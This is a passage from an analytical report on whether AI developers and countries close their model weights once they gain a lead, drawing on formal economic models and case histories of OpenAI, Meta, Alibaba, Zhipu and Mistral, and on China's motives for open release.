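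A company or country that takes the lead can therefore become much less open without withdrawing anything or announcing a change of policy. Google would pass any test of openness based only on whether Android's code is still free. To detect a reversal in AI, observers would have to compare what a developer publishes with what it sells, including how much weaker the open model is, how much later it appears and which tools come with it. The terms for large hosts also matter, especially if they tighten from one release to the next.

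## What formal models say about who gains from opening

The Android case cannot show when leaders in general would want to become less open. Several researchers have tried to answer that question mathematically, by working out when a developer gains more than it loses from opening its model. Some of their results support the reversal claim, but the reasons for closing differ between theories, and not all involve a lead over a rival.

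### A race in which only the margin counts

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, describe AI development as a race between players, which can be companies or countries. Each player either opens its model or keeps it closed. The progress of player i is

μᵢ = dᵢ + δᵢaᵢ + (the sum of Δⱼᵢaⱼ over all rivals j)

- μᵢ is player i's final position in the race.
- dᵢ is the position it would reach by its own work if nobody opened.
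- aᵢ is 1 if player i opens and 0 if it stays closed, and aⱼ is the same for a rival j.
- δᵢ is what player i gains from outsiders by opening, such as bug fixes, improvements and a reputation that attracts good researchers.
- Δⱼᵢ is what player i gains when rival j opens.

Players do not care about progress for its own sake. The payoff uᵢ is the distance to the best rival:

uᵢ = μᵢ − (the highest μⱼ among the rivals)

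For the leader this is the size of its lead. For everyone else it is a negative number, the distance to the leader.

A player therefore opens if its own gain, δᵢ, is at least as large as the resulting rise in the best rival's position. The best rival may be a different player after the opening than before it. A combination of choices is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

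Suppose A starts at 100, B at 95 and C at 60, and each gains 5 points from the community by opening. A's release gives B 8 points and C 30. B's release gives A 2 and C 30. C's release gives A and B 1 each. The table shows each player's final score, with its payoff in brackets.

| Who opens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 (+5) | 95 (−5) | 60 (−40) |
| B and C | 103 (+2) | 101 (−2) | 95 (−8) |
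| A, B and C | 108 (−17) | 109 (−16) | 125 (+16) |
| Only C | 101 (+5) | 96 (−5) | 65 (−36) |
| Only B | 102 (+2) | 100 (−2) | 90 (−12) |

The second row is stable because any player that switched alone would lose ground. If A opened too, it would go from 2 points ahead to 17 behind. If B closed, it would fall from 2 points behind the leader to 5 behind, and if C closed, it would fall from 8 behind to 12. No other combination in this example is stable, so the leader stays closed and the two trailing players open, as the reversal claim predicts.

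The leader, A, also loses when the others open. A's lead is 5 points if nobody opens and 2 if B and C do. A would be better off if someone stopped B from publishing, although total progress would be lower.

When everyone opens, the table shows C jumping from last place to 125, well ahead of the two players it learned from. This result is suspect because Mladenovic and colleagues assume that gains from different releases are independent and add up. In reality, C would learn many of the same things from both rivals' models. The example doesn't depend on this assumption, though, because even if C stayed behind the others, A's opening would put B ahead of A by 109 to 108.

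Only B's choice depends on the positions in the race. A's release would give every rival more than the 5 points A would gain, so A stays closed wherever it stands. C's release would give every rival less than 5 points, so C always opens. B's release would give 2 points to A and 30 to C, but B still opens because C is too far back to become its best rival. If C started at 90, B's release would put C ahead of everyone, and B would stay closed.

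Mladenovic and colleagues also let players open partially, for example by publishing weights without the rest. With C at 90, B would then open about a fifth of the way, to the point where C draws level with A. A stable combination always exists in this version. In the all-or-nothing version, determining whether a stable combination exists in which somebody opens is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast as the number of players grows, though the problem is easy to solve with three.

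### With two players the size of the gap cancels out

In a race between two countries, each has only one rival, and the first country's payoff simplifies to

u₁ = (d₁ − d₂) + a₁(δ₁ − Δ₁₂) − a₂(δ₂ − Δ₂₁)

The first country receives the gap between the countries, d₁ − d₂, whatever it does. Its own choice, a₁, appears only in the middle term, so it opens if its own gain, δ₁, exceeds its rival's gain from the same release, Δ₁₂. If the two gains are equal, it is indifferent.

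Suppose a country gains 5 points by opening and its rival gains 2. Opening improves the country's margin by 3 points, whether it is 40 points behind, 1 point behind or 40 points ahead. If the rival gains 8 instead, opening reduces the country's margin by 3 points in every case. A country could therefore keep the same policy, open or closed, after taking the lead or falling behind.

The same is true in the three-player example. If A and B swap starting positions, so that B has 100 and A has 95, and all the gains stay the same, B still does better by opening even though it now leads. Its lead is 8 points if it opens and 5 if it doesn't. A still stays closed, although it now trails.

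Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that players lower in the race have an incentive to open. This does not follow from the gap alone. It depends on an added assumption about who learns from whom, which they call reasonable: a weak player's release has only a limited impact on the leaders.

The assumption is plausible because a weak developer has more to learn from a strong one than vice versa. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of restraint between a leading and a following country, similarly assumes that knowledge spreads from the leader to the follower, and that this stops if the follower overtakes.

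The race formula can include this effect. Suppose that the rival gains 2 points from any release, plus a quarter of the opener's lead if it has one. A country that gains 5 points from opening will open until it is 12 points ahead, when the rival's gain also reaches 5, and will close beyond that. This matches the reversal claim, but the turning point depends on the quarter, which is an invented figure. If the rival gained only a twentieth of the lead, the country would stay open until it was 60 points ahead.

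For China and the United States, then, the important unknown is how much each learns from the other's weights. Nobody has measured this in units that would fit the formula. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. Developers in both countries took up the major open models at similar rates just after release, but adoption then levelled off earlier among Americans and kept growing among the Chinese. This suggests that China gets more out of open models than the United States does. But papers by researchers at American companies often refer to Chinese models, so the United States gains something too. These counts of use and mentions may be a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

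Jin and colleagues also compared official releases with versions that outsiders had modified. The best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals in every size class, but their advantage narrowed as models grew. A developer may therefore get less help from the community as it moves to larger models, and have less reason to open them, even if it is still behind.

Some of what the community produces also helps everyone. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run open models themselves, found that members especially valued tools that work with many models, such as llama.cpp. A tool that helps both sides equally leaves the margin between them unchanged, so it gives neither a reason to open.

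The formula also gives different results for a company and for its country. If Moonshot publishes a model and DeepSeek learns from it, Moonshot's rival gains, but so does China. So Moonshot could have reason to keep its weights closed even when Beijing has reason to want them published.

### Faster improvement or immediate revenue

Unlike the race formula, Mahyar Habibi's theory in *Open Sourcing GPTs* starts with prices and customers. In Habibi's theory, a technology firm owns a language model that is better than the best free one. The firm uses the model in its own applications and can also license it to other companies. In each period, the firm decides whether to keep the model closed for now or open it permanently.

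If the firm opens the model, outside companies use it for free, and the computing they use to adapt it improves it, so the firm's own applications earn more. If the firm keeps the model closed, it collects licence fees but has to improve the model by itself. Companies that won't pay use the free alternative and improve that instead. Habibi shows that a firm planning to stay closed charges less than the price that would bring in the most money today, because every customer it drives away strengthens the free alternative.

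Outsiders will pay for a firm's model only to the extent that it is better than the free alternative. When that advantage is small, licences bring in little, so the firm gives up little by opening. As the advantage grows, so do the fees the firm would give up. Habibi proves that, for a given quality of the free alternative, if there is a quality at which the firm is indifferent between opening and closing, it opens any model below that level and closes any model above it. In his simulations, the percentage lead at which firms close stays roughly constant as free models improve. If the open community is bad enough at improving models, a firm closes even a model that is only slightly better than the free one.

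A firm's willingness to open also depends on its size, which Habibi measures as the share of all suitable applications that the firm owns. A firm with very few applications would hardly benefit from a better model, so it prefers licence fees. A firm that owns most of them already does most of the improving itself and gains little from outsiders. Firms in between are the most willing to open, because they own enough applications to profit from a better model and can still draw on plenty of outside work. Even the largest technology companies own only a modest share of the applications that could use a language model, which would put them in this middle group.

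A government that counted all of its country's software as its own would own more than any company. By the same reasoning, it might want models open when the companies that built them did not. This extends the theory, which covers only profit-maximising firms.

A leader may also want to weaken open development by others. Habibi compared an effective open community with a much less effective one. A firm with a small lead does better with the effective community because it plans to open its model and get help, while a firm with a large lead does better with the ineffective one because the free competitor improves more slowly. If these firms could influence the rules, they would support open models while their lead was small and lobby against them once it was large. Of these theories, this one comes closest to the claim that a new leader would welcome release limits, at least on other people's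 models.

The theory fits the reversal claim less neatly than this suggests, because it concerns a lead over the best free model, not over all models. Moonshot may have such a lead while still trailing Anthropic. Taken literally, the theory implies that Moonshot would close its models if that lead grew large enough. But the theory includes only one developer with a closed model to sell, and Habibi names competition between developers as a subject for further work. A closed Kimi would have to compete with Claude and GPT for customers, which would hold down its licence fees, so Moonshot would give up less revenue by opening it. If Moonshot overtook both, it could charge higher fees and would give up more by staying open. With competition added, the theory supports the reversal claim well for companies that sell models.

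Some evidence supports the assumption that customers weigh price against quality. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, one study of a marketplace for models found that the shares of open and closed models moved with their relative price and capability. But *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that users of closed models have kept paying several times the price of open ones. This is partly because switching is costly and some customers need a supplier they can hold responsible. A developer may therefore be able to profit from closing with a smaller lead than the theory requires, or with no lead.

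*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) leaves out rival developers. In its game, the developer of a general-purpose model shares revenue with a specialist firm that adapts the model to a particular use. For a given revenue split and degree of openness, the specialist adds as much performance to a strong model as to a weak one. But the developer of a stronger model gives up more income by opening it and faces higher costs to document and release it, so developers of strong models tend to close them.

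A developer would close its models once they were good enough to sell, even if it had not overtaken its rivals. By Qiu and colleagues' reasoning, a Chinese laboratory could do that while still months behind the Americans.

### A leader that expects competition

Closing a model is not always the best way to keep customers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) studies an established developer that has the market to itself at first and then faces a new competitor. The developer's customer is a company that builds an application on the model. Openness in the paper covers documentation, tools and permissions as well as weights.

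More openness makes it cheaper for the customer to adapt the established developer's model. It also makes it cheaper to move to the competitor later, since some of the published tools and techniques work with both. But the customer learns as it works, and what it learns about one model may be no use with another. With both developers charging the same low price in the second period, the customer stays if

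kQ ≥ η

where η is how open the established developer was in the first period, Q is how much work the customer put into adapting the model, and k is how much useful experience each unit of that work produces.

The developer chooses its price and its openness together. The next table applies their formulas to the values used in one of their examples.

| Strength of learning, k | First price | Openness, as a share of the maximum | Who keeps the customer |
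|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.192 | High | 100% | The competitor |
| 0.192 to 0.237 | High | 21%, rising to 28% | The established developer |
| 0.237 to 0.267 | Low | 76%, rising to nearly 100% | The established developer |

When customers learn little from using the model, the developer expects to lose them anyway, so it opens fully to increase use now and charges a high price while it still has them. When they learn more, keeping them becomes worthwhile, and the developer withholds material that would help them leave. When they learn a lot, it cuts its price so that they use the model heavily and build up experience, and it can then be much more open without losing them.

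A leader that faces competition may favour openness, either because it has given up on keeping its customers or because it is confident of keeping them. Google's position with Android resembles the second case.

The return to openness occurs only under narrow conditions, though. If some of the customer's experience also helps with the competitor's model, the customer becomes harder to keep. In the example, the low-price, very open strategy disappears even when only a small part of that experience carries over. Language models are fairly easy to swap, so developers may seldom be able to retain customers this way.

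In another version, the competitor has to pay a fixed cost to enter the market. The leader may then open only up to the point where entry would become profitable. But if the cost is too high for anyone to recover, even using everything the leader published, the leader can open fully and still face no competitor. A decisive lead would then make openness safe, which reverses the usual prediction. Liang Wenfeng makes a similar case for publishing DeepSeek's weights.

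Two assumptions make the theory a weak guide to a race for the frontier. Xu and colleagues assume that the developers' basic models are equally capable, so the leader has a head start and more customers but no better technology. They also assume that customers use the developer's own paid service. This leaves out the main commercial risk of publishing weights, which is that people will download them and run them elsewhere without paying the developer. The theory works best for a company like Alibaba, their main example, which publishes Qwen models and also sells hosting for them.

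### What is missing from the formulas

None of these theories includes the harm that a released model might do. If the two-country race included it, a country would open only if its own gain exceeded its rival's gain plus whatever harm it cares about. A leader whose releases add more danger than its rival's would then have another reason to close.

Other researchers focus mainly on harm. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) asks whether attackers or defenders wait longer when a developer withholds a model. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a developer can release a model to everyone at once, give defenders a head start, or withhold it from both sides. The paper weighs the protection from a head start against a penalty for each round of delay. A developer in that game may hold a model back for a while and then publish it, which would look like a reversal in the short run.

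The models also leave out the aims of governments. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* describes how Chinese laboratories benefit from state-guided investment funds, public spending on computing infrastructure and vouchers that cut the cost of computing. If a government made openness a condition of such help, a company might keep publishing when, according to the models, it should close. The government could also withdraw the help or forbid publication even if the company's market had not changed.

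Military use would change how much a government cares about its rival's gain. In the race formula, a rival's point counts as much against a country as its own point counts for it, so a country that gained 5 points by opening and gave its rival 4 would open. If it feared that the rival would use the model to find weaknesses in its defences, it might count each of the rival's points double, and then it would stay closed. This matters more as models become more useful to armed forces, and it could make a trailing country close as well as a leading one.

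Finally, the theories leave out limits on the supply of chips. Firms in Habibi's model can buy as much computing as they want, and the race formula treats the gains from a release as fixed numbers. In practice, the same weights are worth more to a country with the chips to run and improve them, which may increase the American gain from Chinese releases. A shortage also reduces what a laboratory gives up by opening its weights. While Moonshot was turning subscribers away, it could not have earned much more by keeping its weights private. If it could buy enough chips to serve everyone, closing would become more profitable, even if its models were no closer to the frontier.

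## What AI companies did when they caught up or fell behind

Habibi's theory predicts that a firm will close a model once it is far enough ahead of the best free alternative. He compared that prediction with what developers had done, and on average they behaved as he expected. But several companies closed their best models while they were well behind, and some changed their policy when their position had not changed.

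### Eighty-six models

For *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi used a Stanford University database of AI models and kept the 86 that had a score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing earns 25 points out of 100. He calculated each model's lead by subtracting the score of the best open model available when it came out. Then he fitted a straight line relating that lead to whether the developer had published the weights:

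chance of open release = α + β × lead + γ × type of developer

- α is the starting level.
- β is the change in the chance for each extra point of lead.
- γ is the difference that goes with being a particular type of developer, such as a for-profit company.

He estimated β at between −0.010 and −0.011, which means a 10-point lead over the best open model went with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of open release. If a model that matched the best open one had a 50% chance of open release, a model 10 points better would have about a 40% chance.

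When Habibi added the model's own score to the calculation, the score had almost no effect, and the effect of the lead barely changed. This counts against the idea that developers close a model as soon as it is good enough to sell. It fits better with the idea that customers compare a paid model with a free one and pay only for the improvement.

For-profit developers were 14 to 18 points less likely to publish their models than other developers with the same lead. But Google, Meta and Microsoft, which Habibi grouped together as Big Tech, were 21 points more likely to publish than other for-profit developers, making them about as open as the non-profits. The 21-point estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from about 3 to 39 points. Habibi expected Big Tech to be more open because these companies own many products that a better model would improve. Within the group, Meta published its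 largest models, while Google kept its largest closed and published smaller ones.

Habibi acknowledges that there is no agreed measure of model quality and that MMLU scores exist for only some models, probably the better ones. A more serious problem for the reversal claim is that the regression compares different models and does not follow one company as it moves from behind to ahead. Most of the best closed models came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if those three would have kept their models closed whatever their position, the regression would still show a strong link between a large lead and a closed model.

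The lead is also measured only against open models, so a company in fourth place overall can have a big one. The data are old. The paper appeared in January 2025, the same month as DeepSeek-R1, and none of the ten leading developers in the database was Chinese.

Habibi also looked for ways a developer might benefit from openness. He compared the weekly activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers outside Meta on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with that of about 4,800 programmers on projects unrelated to AI. After Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023, the researchers' activity rose by 40% to 140% relative to the other group, depending on the method. The researchers were becoming more active before the release, so Llama may not have caused all of the increase. Academics accounted for most of the growth in public code, and there was no clear change among researchers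 in industry.

### OpenAI planned to become less open before it had a lead

In January 2016, less than a month after OpenAI was announced, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk in an email that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open." OpenAI later published the email to defend itself against Musk's accusation that it had put profit ahead of the public good. OpenAI chose a document that helped its case, but Sutskever wrote it before the dispute began.

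His reason was safety. He was responding to an article about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system rapidly becomes far more powerful. According to the text on Internal Tech Emails, he argued that if this happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help "someone unscrupulous" with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He also wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", as VentureBeat quotes the email.

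The recruitment remark is good evidence for Motive, since a little-known laboratory was sharing its work partly to attract staff. But when Sutskever wanted to stop sharing depended on how close the world was to powerful AI, not on whether the laboratory was ahead. A laboratory in last place could have accepted the same argument.

OpenAI says its research led it to realise in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing. It still published GPT-2, one of the strongest text generators of its day, in 2019, though it held back the largest version for months over concerns about misuse. It sold GPT-3, which was far better than any open alternative, only as a hosted service. By then it had a large lead over open models, an enormous computing bill and a four-year-old safety argument for closing, any one of which would have been enough reason to keep GPT-3 closed. The plan did not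 originate in the need for money, because the email predates it, but that need may well have determined when OpenAI carried out the plan.

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss, its first open language models since GPT-2. It launched the stronger GPT-5 the same week but kept it closed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was excited for the world to build on open technology from the United States. Before the release, OpenAI was at or near the front overall but had no current model that people could download, and many who wanted one were using Chinese models. This suggests that a leader can become more open again in a part of the market where it is behind, as long as it can do so without releasing its best model.

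### Meta changed course three times

Meta should be the hardest case for the reversal claim, because it earns its money from advertising. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that releasing the Llama models "doesn't undercut our revenue" as it would for closed providers, because Meta did not depend on selling access to them (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He also expected Llama to become the most advanced family of models in the industry from 2025, so he was in effect promising that Meta would keep releasing its models openly while in the lead.

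Meta's Llama models never took the lead. In July 2025, while Meta was still behind, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source." In spring 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first product of its new Superintelligence Labs, as a closed model. It led on some health and multimodal tests but fell short in coding and agentic work, according to *Life After Llama*. Meta therefore closed its flagship while it was behind, which is the opposite of what the reversal claim predicts.

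Meta returned to open weights in August 2026, when it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model, and promised to do the same for Muse Spark 1.2, then its best model on the market. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, suggested that the company wanted to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to reassure investors. Zuckerberg gave a more public-spirited reason in an essay, arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. According to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*, he also said that Meta was resuming open releases now that its new laboratory was up and running, and that an independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases.

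On October 12, 2026, Meta launched Muse Wonder. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI laboratory, called the Wonder models "true frontier models" in an interview (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*). Meta offered them to developers through a paid interface and to subscribers of its coding tool (Meta, 2026, *Muse Wonder*). It would not say whether it would ever publish their weights.

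Three days later Meta published the Muse Spark weights, as promised, but the model was no longer its best. Wang said that, for security and performance reasons, Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). In 2023 and 2024, by contrast, the Llama models Meta published were the best it had.

Meta's decision in October 2026 is the clearest example of a company withholding its best model after catching up, though the evidence that Meta had caught up comes mostly from its own benchmarks. Meta had also begun selling developers access to its models that summer, so Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that open releases didn't undercut the company's revenue no longer applied. Meta caught up and started selling access within about three months, and we can't tell which mattered more to the decision. The greater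 added risk of releasing a frontier model could also explain it.

### Companies that closed while they were behind

The best American closed models were still a step ahead of their Chinese competitors in early 2026, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress. Chinese companies had therefore trailed throughout, yet their policies varied between companies and changed over time.

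Zhipu (now also known as Z.ai) kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but changed its mind after DeepSeek published R1. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes an interview in which Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, explained that the company had realised it could become famous by publishing a model and still get some business. A company has to "expand the cake first", he said, and only then take a piece. He also thought that a Chinese company had to publish its models to enter the American market, because customers there "just don't accept your API", meaning hosted access to the model.

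Zhipu was behind both before and after this decision, so its position cannot explain the change. It had watched DeepSeek become famous and drawn a conclusion about marketing. Li's remark about the cake suggests what might come next, since he describes openness as the stage before taking a larger share of the profit.

Alibaba has published most of its Qwen models but sold Qwen 3 Max only as a hosted service. In January 2026, Chinese media reported that the company's technical team wanted to release weights in full, while management prioritized revenue from hosted access. Cheung and Wang think this disagreement may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, the cloud division's chief technology officer. Alibaba later kept Qwen 3.7 closed as well. According to The Strategist, Alibaba was the only company that had published flagship weights and then quietly stepped back from doing so.

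ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has kept its Doubao models and its best image and video generators closed, while publishing some other models. Like Zhipu, it trails the American laboratories. But it already has an enormous audience in China, where it earns its money and where the leading American chatbots are not officially available, so it has little need to give away its best model to become known.

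Mistral, the leading French developer, made its name with open models in 2023. The next year it withheld the weights of its first flagship, Mistral Large, although OpenAI's best model was stronger. It was also behind when it later returned to publishing flagships. Kitson reports that in October 2026 Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, as a challenge to Chinese dominance among open models.

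### Counting the cases

If the reversal claim is right, a company will publish its best model while it is behind and keep it closed when it is ahead or level. The table compares that prediction with each decision a company made about its best models, and leaves out promises.

| Company and date | Position | Best models | Fits the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 (GPT-2) | Among the leaders | Open, after a delay | No |
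| OpenAI, from 2020 (GPT-3 and later) | Ahead | Closed | Yes |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | At or near the front | Closed, with weaker models open | Yes |
| Meta, 2023–24 (Llama) | Behind | Open | Yes |
| Meta, spring 2026 (Muse Spark) | Behind | Closed | No |
| Meta, October 2026 (Muse Wonder) | About level | Closed, with an older model open | Yes |
| Mistral, 2024 | Behind | Closed | No |
| Mistral, October 2026 (Large 4) | Behind | Open | Yes |
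| Zhipu, 2024 | Behind | Closed | No |
| Zhipu, after DeepSeek-R1 | Behind | Open | Yes |
| Alibaba, earlier Qwen models | Behind | Open | Yes |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 Max and 3.7 | Behind | Closed | No |
| ByteDance (Doubao) | Behind | Closed | No |

Seven of the 13 decisions fit the pattern, about as many as chance would produce. Companies at or near the front kept their best models closed in three of four cases, and the exception, GPT-2, dates from a time when hardly anyone would have paid for a language model. Trailing companies published in four cases and closed in five, so they account for five of the six decisions that don't fit. Being ahead does seem to make a company close its best model, but we can predict very little about what a company will do from the fact that it is behind.

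A different list of companies would change the score. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have published their best models while behind, would raise it. Cohere, a Canadian start-up, would lower it, because it has never led the field and Habibi lists it among the developers that kept their models mostly closed. Baidu would add one case for and one against, because, according to Stanford HAI, it pursued a closed strategy and then began publishing some of its flagship models.

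The claim concerns what a company does when it moves from behind to the front, and only two of these companies, OpenAI and Meta, have made that move. Both have closed flagships. This is a small sample, and Meta's case dates only from October 2026. No Chinese company has yet made the same move.

### Open in part

Some of these decisions are hard to classify because companies have found ways to publish weights while keeping much of the commercial value.

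One way to release open weights without giving up a lead is to delay the release. Meta published the Muse Spark weights 66 days after promising them, and in the meantime it launched a stronger model. If Meta does this regularly, its paid model will always be better than its open one. Customers who want the best model will still have to pay, and Meta can truthfully say that it supports open weights. A delay also gives defenders time to prepare for misuse, so the motive is not necessarily commercial.

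Companies can also adjust the licence. Meta barred commercial use of the first Llama model, then allowed it with Llama 2. In 2026 it released the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer under the very permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but gave the stronger Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, a tighter licence of its own. Meta described this licence as having "limited commercial terms" in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), though many developers can use the model for free. Chen (2026) noted the conditions in her headline, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*.

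Regulation also gives companies a reason to care about these details. The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of truly open-source models from some paperwork if the models pose no systemic risk. Kitson thinks this suits Meta's strategy. The benefit is probably greater for a model like Glimmer, because restrictions on commercial use could disqualify a licence, and a very powerful model loses the exemption whatever its licence.

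Chinese developers may go further and charge the companies that run their models. *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Goldman Sachs predicted a shift to "paid weights", in which cloud platforms would pay a licensing fee to host models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2. People use these models heavily around the world, but the developers earn almost nothing from it. Moonshot had already taken a step towards this with its Kimi K3 licence, which provides for separate agreements with large hosts. In an analysis on the Danish site ugebrev.dk, Goldman also predicts more Chinese models with open weights and commercial terms.

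In the earlier example of the $100 service, competition among the many firms hosting a free model drives the price down to the $30 cost of computing, and the developer gets nothing. If the developer charges hosts a fee of $20 per customer, the price rises to $50 and the customer still saves $50. A developer that had spent $500 million on training would recover it after 25 million customers.

The developer could not charge hosts much more than its model's advantage over the best free model is worth to them, because they would switch. It would also struggle to collect from hosts in countries where it could not enforce the licence. Still, paid weights weaken the commercial case for closing, whether a company is catching up or has already caught up. They do not prevent misuse, because a criminal can download the files without paying.

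The most common compromise is to publish small models and keep the large ones closed. Google has done this for years, and OpenAI and ByteDance also combine open models with closed flagships. Meta trained Glimmer by distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, so it could publish Glimmer without publishing Muse Spark. Leaders and trailing companies both do this, so what a company does with its best model is much more informative about its attitude to openness than the number of open models it has published, which is poor evidence.

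### Revenue, investors and computing costs

Revenue explains several cases that rank does not. A company that can sell access to its model has a reason to keep it closed even when better models exist, as Alibaba's managers evidently thought. Zhipu opened its models partly because Americans would not buy hosted access from a Chinese company, so it gave up little by publishing the weights. Companies that are behind often have trouble selling access, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart. ByteDance is behind but can still sell access, and it keeps its models closed, which fits the revenue explanation better.

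A company with revenue from another business can afford to release open models, but it may still keep them closed. *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta and Google can both subsidise their models with advertising, unlike laboratories that depend on subscriptions and hosted access. Google has nevertheless kept its flagships closed. Meta kept its own flagship, Muse Spark, closed in spring 2026, before it began selling developers access to its models that summer. It therefore had no such business to protect at the time, though it may already have been planning one.

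Pressure from investors is harder to use as an explanation because it can lead a company either to release open models or to charge for them. Meta could reassure its investors with an impressive open model in August 2026 and with a paid one in October. OpenAI's need for outside money pushed it towards products it could charge for. Unless we know what investors wanted at the time, almost any decision can be attributed to their pressure.

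Computing costs can also encourage or discourage openness, but their effect is more predictable. A company with a large training bill has reason to sell access to its model rather than release the weights. If it lacks the chips to serve customers, it has less access to sell and so loses less by releasing them. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, compared with under $40 billion for their Chinese counterparts, according to figures that Cheung and Wang cite. Shao and Graylin attribute Chinese openness to a shortage of chips, so a better supply could end some of that openness before Chinese laboratories catch up.

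On July 19, 2026, after months of keeping its newest flagship closed, Alibaba said that Qwen 3.8 would be open. President Xi Jinping had just endorsed openness in a speech in Shanghai, which The Strategist offers as an explanation. The factors above don't account for the change, because Alibaba had not suddenly fallen further behind or lost its paying customers.

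## Why China backs open weights and what has begun to change

If Xi's speech did persuade Alibaba, the future of Chinese open weights depends partly on why the government supports them. Officials, scholars and company founders have given several reasons, and a Chinese lead would remove only some of them.

### What China gains, and for how long

Chinese laboratories are short of chips. According to a document posted on GitHub, which Cheung and Wang cite, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of American computing capacity and was two years behind as a result. A founder talking to investors has reason to stress how much hardware he lacks, and two years is much longer than the 93 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the closed frontier in Raschka's comparison. The two figures could both be right, because good engineering can partly replace chips. Wu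 Yanjun (武延军, 2025), in *DeepSeek引发的AI创新和开源生态发展的思考* ("Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development: lessons from DeepSeek"), describes this as using software to make up for hardware.

Open release eases the shortage of computing because outsiders do some of the work of improving and running the model on their own computers. A laboratory that took the lead with few chips would still want that help. But if the shortage is what holds China back, as Liang believes, China will probably take the lead only after the shortage has eased, when this reason for openness no longer applies.

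Chinese chipmakers have a longer-lasting interest in open weights. Nvidia is hard to displace because programmers have spent years writing for CUDA, the company's software for running programs on its chips. Liang told the investors that Chinese products were "rapidly dismantling" this advantage, although production was still too low and it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. When a laboratory publishes its weights, any chipmaker can tune its products to that model without asking permission.

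In December 2026, the developer MiniMax unveiled its M4 model. Running on Huawei's 950DT chip, M4 delivered three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300, even though the Huawei chip has half the memory and 13% of the computing power. The models differed as well as the chips, and MiniMax credits M4's design for the result. M4's weights were not yet public, so a laboratory and a chipmaker can evidently fit a model to a chip in private. But publishing the weights lets every other chipmaker do the same and gives customers a model to run on the chips they buy.

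Nvidia gives away its Nemotron models for the same reason, which would still apply if China took the lead. *开源大模型DeepSeek 实现三个“首次” 应借助开源顺势推动AI 普惠化平权化发展* (2025), a policy brief on a Commerce Ministry website, predicted that cheaper models would lead to the large-scale use of related hardware, software and services. China would gain more from this if it had the best models and chips to spare than it does now, when its factories cannot make enough chips.

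Officials talk most openly about influence in developing countries. The State Council's 2025 plan for applying AI across the economy promised to help these countries build their abilities. Xi returned to the subject in Shanghai in July 2026, when 29 countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization there. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, expects that countries given open models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it," which he calls "using technology to carry rules."

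People abroad have taken up Chinese open models. Downloads of them overtook those of American open models in 2025, Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Alibaba's Qwen, and developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen. But this is evidence of use, and Cheung and Wang give no case of a country adopting a Chinese rule because of a model. If China took the lead, it would still want this influence, and it could get much of it by giving away models a step below its best. Many of the intended users could not afford the hardware to run a model with trillions of parameters anyway.

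China also wants to avoid depending on foreign services. At a roundtable that the Supreme People's Court convened in May 2026, Gu Lingyun of Peking University described open weights as "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty." A government that relies on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, cannot inspect the model and may lose access without warning. Anthropic's customers lost access this way in June, when an American order against foreign access led the company to switch off its most advanced models for everyone.

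A domestic closed model would keep the data in China and let the authorities inspect it, but its owner could still cut users off. Zhang and his co-author Xu Lei therefore argue that institutions need the weights themselves. With the weights, ministries, banks and the army can run a model offline and train it on classified data.

The wish for independence is a good reason for Chinese institutions to have the weights, but it doesn't justify giving them to the rest of the world, since Beijing could tell laboratories to deliver the files privately to approved users. Public releases mattered more in the early days, when the weights Chinese laboratories needed were American. Many of those laboratories built on Meta's Llama, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. China would still want independence if it took the lead, but it could satisfy that wish without publishing anything.

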